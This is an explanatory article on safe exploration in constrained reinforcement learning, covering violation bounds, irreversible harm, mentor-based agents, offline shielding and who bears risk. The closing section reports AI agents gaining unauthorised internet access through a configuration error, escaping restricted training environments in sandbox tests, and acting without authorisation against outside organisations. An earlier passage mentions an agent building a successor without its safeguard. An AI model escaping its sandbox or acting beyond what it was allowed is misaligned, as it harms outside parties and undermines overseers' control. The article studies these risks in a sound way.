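The experiments compared the algorithms in two small simulations, averaging results over 20 runs. In one, the agent moved around a circle of three states. In the other, which had 21 states, a wireless station had to keep a media buffer from running empty while using its fast service for no more than half of the ten steps on average. The safe starting policy had a cost limit one-fifth as high as the real one. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives a starting phase of about 4,000 episodes for the circle and 550,000 for the buffer. Running 550,000 episodes would hardly be practical on a real robot.

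In the buffer problem, OptCMDP learned fastest, but its total excess over the limit was large. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, yet DOPE learned much faster, so a good part of OptPess-LP's delay came from its algorithm rather than the requirement to stay within the limit. The results support the idea that tolerating some excess speeds up learning, though in neither problem does exceeding the limit damage the agent or end an episode early, as a crash would.

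The choice of starting policy had a smaller effect than one might expect from the formulas. A starting policy closer to the limit has a smaller margin, which worsens the regret bound, but in the experiments such policies led to somewhat lower regret. One likely reason is that they earned more reward during the long starting phase.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Suppose a robot has a 5% risk limit and alternates each episode between a policy with 9% risk and one with 1% risk. If cumulative constraint violation counts episodes below the limit as negative, they cancel the episodes above it and the total stays near zero. If it counts only the excess, the total after 1,000 episodes is 500 × 0.04 = 20 and keeps growing.

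Many of the guarantees let safer episodes cancel out violations. Efroni and colleagues count only the excess for OptCMDP, but for their faster primal-dual algorithms they could prove only the weaker kind of bound, which allows cancellation. These algorithms subtract a weighted penalty for cost from the reward. After each episode, they raise the weight if the policy exceeded the limit and lower it if the policy was safer than necessary. The adjustments can overshoot, so the policy swings back and forth across the limit.

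Liu and colleagues use such an algorithm when the agent knows that a safe policy with a certain cost exists but doesn't know the policy itself. They prove that the cumulative constraint violation stays below a constant however long the agent trains. The algorithm sets its target below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time, and in the proof this margin cancels the errors, so the constant doesn't cap the number of episodes that exceed the limit. The 2026 paper by Liu, Li and Yang also allows cancellation in its bound on constraint violation during learning.

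Müller and colleagues object that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing in the one before. To damp the swings, they add one term to the algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy and another that keeps the penalty weight from growing too large. They count only the excess and prove that both totals grow no faster than K^0.93. The share of episodes above the limit by any fixed amount therefore shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. Halving the bound on that share would take about 20,000 times as much training, compared with four times as much if the totals were bounded by √K.

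In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard algorithm kept exceeding the limit, while the swings of the damped one died down. The damped algorithm's settings were chosen by experiment because those from the theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. The standard algorithm did better when safe episodes could cancel unsafe ones.

Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024) have since closed the gap in the theory. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* proves a √K bound without cancellation for an algorithm that is also efficient to run.

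Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The alternating robot has about 50 collisions in 1,000 trips, the same as a robot that stays at 5% throughout. Letting low-risk trips cancel high-risk ones is therefore legitimate if only the total number of accidents matters. It is not legitimate if each trip exposes different people, who are each entitled to the 5% limit. It is also a problem when training stops, because the last policy may be the one with the 9% risk.

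### Does any theorem show that early violations prevent later ones?

The closest result is in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024). The agent knows that a safe policy exists, with some margin, but doesn't know what it is. In the first stage, the algorithm searches for this policy and may exceed the limit. It stops when its estimate of the policy and its constraint cost is reliable enough, and the number of episodes this takes does not depend on how long training lasts. In the second stage, it mixes the safe policy with one that aims for higher reward, giving the safe policy enough weight to keep each episode within the limit with high probability. The cumulative violation stays below a constant, even though episodes under the limit don't offset those over it.

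Here the agent does use early violations to get the information that prevents later ones. But the early violations need not be small, and they are necessary only because the agent doesn't know a safe policy at the start. The same paper has a version for an agent that does know one, which can skip the first stage and stay within the limit throughout.

The main results compare as follows, where "sublinear" means that the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes:

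| Method | Safe policy known? | Reward regret | Cumulative constraint violation | Can episodes cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | No | √K | √K | No |
| Damped primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | No | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | No |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | Only its cost | √K / m | Constant | Yes |
| Two-stage search (Stradi and colleagues) | No | Sublinear | Constant | No |
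| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | √K / m | Zero | No |
| DOPE (Bura and colleagues) | Yes | √K / m | Zero | No |

Stradi and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm's cumulative constraint violation grows more slowly than √K, its regret bound must get worse as the safety margin shrinks. Strict safety therefore slows learning in this sense, but the theorem doesn't imply that an agent that exceeds the limit more at first will exceed it less in total.

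Constrained MDPs are poorly suited to showing that exploration makes an agent safer, because they do not reward an agent for being safer than the limit. When taking more risk earns more reward, the best policy takes as much risk as the limit allows. The warehouse robot starts in the long corridor with a 0.1% risk of collision and, if it learns perfectly, ends with a 1% risk, so learning makes it ten times as likely to collide even though it never violates the constraint.

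A theorem about ordinary MDPs comes closer to supporting the claim if the reward measures safety. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each episode without a collision and 0 otherwise. Its regret is then its expected number of extra collisions compared with the safest policy. Liu, Li and Yang cite algorithms for ordinary MDPs whose regret is at most about √(SAH³K), the best possible worst-case bound. An agent that never explores and follows a policy whose collision risk per episode is g above the minimum will have gK extra collisions on average over K episodes. Exploring with these algorithms is therefore guaranteed to lead to fewer expected collisions in total once K is well above SAH³/g².

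For a choice between two routes with risks of 1% and 0.1%, this gives about 25,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. The earlier two-route calculation needed only about 105 because the robot knew in advance which two risks were possible, which the general theorem does not assume. The theorem shows that early accidents can lead to fewer accidents overall, but it lets the agent try anything while exploring, so it does not keep the early risks small.

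## When is a small early risk a bad bet?

The argument for accepting early risk assumes that safer behaviour in later episodes will prevent more violations than the learning causes. In almost all the experiments so far, an agent that had an accident began its next episode undamaged. A real drone that hits a building may never fly again, which would leave no later episodes in which safer behaviour could make up for the accident.

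The warehouse robot that trained without a guard pressed on in its first ten meetings with the fork-lift, collided about nine times, and then learned to reverse. If a collision wrecked the robot, it would have only a 10% chance of surviving the first meeting, and surviving would teach it that pressing on works.

The choice between two routes also changes if a violation wrecks the robot. The familiar route had a 1% risk, and the new one was equally likely to have a risk of 0.1% or 5%. Exploring paid off fairly quickly because the robot gave up on the new route after its first violation. Now the first violation destroys the robot, and until then each safe trip makes the new route look safer, so the robot never has a reason to switch back. Trying the new route is therefore a single gamble. Over 100 episodes, the robot has a 46% chance of surviving if it switches to the new route and a 37% chance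 if it stays on the familiar one. Switching is still better because the familiar route is also dangerous. If the familiar route had a risk of 0.2%, staying on it would give the robot an 82% chance of surviving, and switching would be a bad mistake. Irreversible harm therefore counts most heavily against exploring when the agent already has a much safer option, which may be to do nothing.

### Keeping a way back

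An environment is ergodic if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can then recover from every mistake, so it can explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited. But a helicopter can't recover from a crash, and Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before they had explored much with this method.

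Their method lets the engineer choose a safety level p, such as 98%. The agent holds a range of beliefs about what its environment may be like. Suppose someone recalls it at a random moment. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy for which

Σ_M b(M) · Pr(the agent gets home | M) ≥ p

where b(M) is the probability the agent gives to the possible environment M. Among the acceptable policies, it picks the one with the highest expected reward, including a bonus for visiting places it knows little about.

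The same return policy has to work in every possible environment. Suppose a rover can drive into a crater that has one passable exit, either north or south, and trying the wrong side will strand it. A way out certainly exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of choosing it, so entering is unsafe if the required probability of return is above 50%.

Averaging over the possibilities can also mislead. If a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable, the average model gives each attempt a 50% chance of success, so it predicts that a rover will eventually get out if it keeps trying. In fact, the rover has a 50% chance of being stuck there forever.

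Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This condition uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. The program first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. This approach is cautious and can overestimate risk. In one small example, it estimated a 40% chance of getting stranded when the true chance was 20%.

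They tested the method on a simulated rover in an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain had fallen:

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
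| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned least. A rover with a 98% constraint based on the average model, without the penalty, did just as badly. With a 100% constraint, safe exploration was impossible. With the penalty, the rover learned nearly five times as much at 70% as at 98%. This is good evidence that accepting some risk of irreversible harm can help an agent explore, although it comes from one stretch of terrain and a 30% chance of losing a rover is not small.

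The safety level also doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission. The published algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home, so the same risk is allowed again each time and can add up.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a later method with similar guarantees that the agent can return, and it needs less computation. The agent starts from a few places known to be safe and moves only to places it can already show to be safe. The method works only if the outcome of every move is certain.

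### An agent that never stops exploring

An agent that explores forever and accepts even a small chance of destruction each time will eventually be destroyed. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a far more general version of this.

The agent has one life with no resets, and it cannot rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The value of its policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero. Both definitions compare the agent's value only with what is achievable from its present position, so an agent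 in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, meaning almost the highest possible reward for ever. The theorem's conclusion covers dangerous events because it applies to any event, though the assumption itself does not concern danger. With probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

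If the event is the agent's own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. They wouldn't apply the word to a chess program, which never had that ability. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, which may continue to have opportunities to destroy itself, but ever more rarely.

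The proof shows that the agent has to try everything, over and over:

1. Take any plan, such as driving off the loading dock, and suppose the agent tries it a certain number of times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the next time the agent drives off the dock, and then gives the highest reward for ever.
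3. The agent's experience fits both environments. In the imaginary one, it keeps missing a perfect future. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual prospects stay clearly worse than that.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in both environments, so it can't stop trying the plan.
5. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least q, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − q)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

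With q = 0.1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. It also assumes that the agent takes seriously the possibility of extremely high rewards just beyond the loading dock. If an engineer can rule out that possibility, the agent doesn't need to keep checking for it.

The conclusion doesn't apply to an agent that explores only for a limited time, because n stops growing. After 50 attempts at 0.1% risk each, the agent has a 95% chance of having survived. An agent can even explore forever if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first attempt has a 1% risk and each later attempt has half the risk of the previous one, the total risk stays below 2%. In both cases, the agent gives up the guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible in every environment.

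Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that has good reason to stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second action always giving 0 and a 25% probability to it giving 1 from the start. Trying it at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to about 99%. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. The example involves no danger, and adding a risk of destruction would give the agent reason to stop sooner.

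The original claim recommends accepting risks early, and this theorem is a good reason to accept them only then. A training program that keeps ε at 0.05 for as long as the agent operates does not limit the risks to the early period.

### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent, Mentee, that explores by handing control to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. The amount to learn is finite, so the probability of handing over falls to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

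A simplified version of Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 cells, where traps gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee is limited because Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs.

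*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent should ask a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes the probability of a catastrophe. It aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole period almost as reliably as the mentor would, while asking less and less often.

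In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for advice less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would and advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where advice about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every group it hasn't asked about.

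Each wrong guess may carry only a tiny risk, but the risks add up. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, the agent has asked about 1,000 of them, and it faces a million situations. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Under the simplest version of the formula, the average risk of a wrong guess is one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly imitates the mentor and asks for help whenever the situation is too different from those it has already asked about. Imitation makes mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the period gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of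 steps on which it asks for help.

That share may fall very slowly. If a single number describes each situation, halving the bound on the share takes 64 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about 4.4 trillion times as many. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), has a bound that reduces the factor for ten numbers to about 4.2 million, which is still far from practical.

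The follow-up also extends the result to MDPs where the agent must earn reward as well as survive, without resets. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so it can't make its first choice safely without help from a mentor who knows which is which.

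Both papers compare the agent with its mentor, so their results are of little use if the mentor is reckless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application in which nobody can act safely almost all the time.

If no mentor is available, the agent may be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that can either abstain for a reward of zero or act and risk a loss of any size. The agent begins with a policy that works in familiar situations and abstains when a situation looks too unfamiliar. This lets it learn while giving priority to avoiding irreparable errors. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn where acting would help.

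Another design, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), leaves the agent in control until the first catastrophic event that a simple rule can describe, then hands control to a mentor. This limits repetition but doesn't prevent the first event. No computer could run the agent exactly as defined. The paper also warns that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

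### Simulators and old records

An agent can crash in a simulator without harming anyone, so it can take risks there that would be unacceptable elsewhere. But the policy it learns may be less safe in the real world if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose a robot's final policy has a 0.1% risk of crashing per trip in simulation, but the simulator misrepresents 2% of real trips, and the robot crashes on a quarter of those. Its real risk is about 0.6%. More training in the same simulator could reduce the 0.1% but not the 0.5% that comes from the simulator's errors.

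Plaut, Zhu and Russell make a similar objection to training only in a controlled laboratory, because an agent with a wide enough range of tasks will eventually meet something new outside the laboratory. Treating the agent's model as uncertain helps. For example, the Mars rover started with a map based on satellite data accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and corrected it with its own measurements of the ground ahead.

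An agent can also learn from records of past behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, it trains on a fixed dataset and does not act until training is over. A common method, SPIBB, starts from the policy that produced the data, called the baseline, and changes it only for actions that appear often enough in the data. The method aims to perform at least about as well as the baseline, but this does not make it safe if the baseline is dangerous.

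Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield calculated from the same data. The engineer has to know which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The program then works as follows:

1. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to turn the counts into an interval MDP.
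2. For each action, it calculates the worst-case risk, counting a failure to reach a goal as a violation.
3. It blocks actions for which this risk exceeds an absolute limit θ. Where no action meets the limit, it uses the same kind of fallback as Brorholt's shield.
4. It removes the blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.
5. It improves this shielded baseline with SPIBB, using only allowed actions.

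If every state has at least one action that meets the limit, then with at least 90% confidence every allowed action has a true risk of at most θ. Like Brorholt's shield, this shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. It also checks that the agent could still reach the goal, but doesn't ensure that it will.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment:

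| Task | States | Limit θ | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 20% | Reach a goal and avoid five traps |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 20% | Keep a boat near the edge of a waterfall without going over |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 20% | Cross slippery ice and avoid holes |
| Pac-Man | about 118,000 | 1% | Cross a small maze with two ghosts |

The experiments added the shield to SPIBB and to DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain results. With small datasets, the shield generally raised both the average reward and the average of the worst ten runs, with a larger gain in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the worst ten shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions did about equally well.

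In Frozen Lake, a negative average reward means that a policy sometimes falls into a hole. The shielded agents almost never learned such a policy. With little data, they stayed out of the holes but didn't reach the goal either. However, average reward is an indirect measure of safety, because a policy that occasionally falls in can still have a positive average.

The Pac-Man result probably depends a lot on the fallback and the known map of possible moves. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show that a single uncertain move has a risk below 1% would take more than 80,000 observations of that move in that state. Galesloot and colleagues also found that the shielded baseline sometimes got worse as the dataset grew. More data narrowed the intervals, so more actions met the fixed limit, and the baseline took some of them.

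Old data let the agent avoid accidents during training, but collecting that data could itself cause accidents. The baseline that collected it chose actions at random half the time in three of the tasks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. On a real river, it would often have gone over the waterfall. Records from careful human drivers would be safer to collect, but they would contain few examples of unusual actions, so a robust shield would tend to block those actions.

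### Who takes the risk and who sets the limit

An early risk that reduces the total number of accidents can still be a bad bet for the people exposed to it. If the warehouse robot learns to use the short corridor, its owner gains from faster deliveries, but a forklift driver who works there during training gains nothing from the early collisions, even if drivers hired later are safer.

Whether a loss is reversible also depends on who bears it. A company with a hundred robots can lose one in a collision and still benefit overall by applying the lesson to the other ninety-nine, but a driver hit by that robot cannot offset the loss in this way.

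In the experiments, researchers set the risk limit, often to get good results. Galesloot and colleagues chose values of θ that worked well with small datasets, which is reasonable in a simulation. But we can't infer from a 20% limit on Frozen Lake how much risk a real person should have to accept.

Developers of large AI models have had to make such decisions about real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its agents had earlier been involved in an incident affecting Hugging Face, an outside company, and OpenAI had early evidence that its next model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI tried to learn at lower risk first by running smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest planned run stayed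 on hold, though it was not testing the shielding methods discussed here. It also introduced monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Small-scale training is a low-risk way to learn only if accidents stay inside the training environment. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days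 after the pause began. Training now runs without internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Earlier in the year, the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

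OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and gives priority to risks that are, among other things, severe and "instantaneous or irremediable". The outside organisations had no comparable say. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity by its agents after it happened. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has called for common safety standards across the industry.
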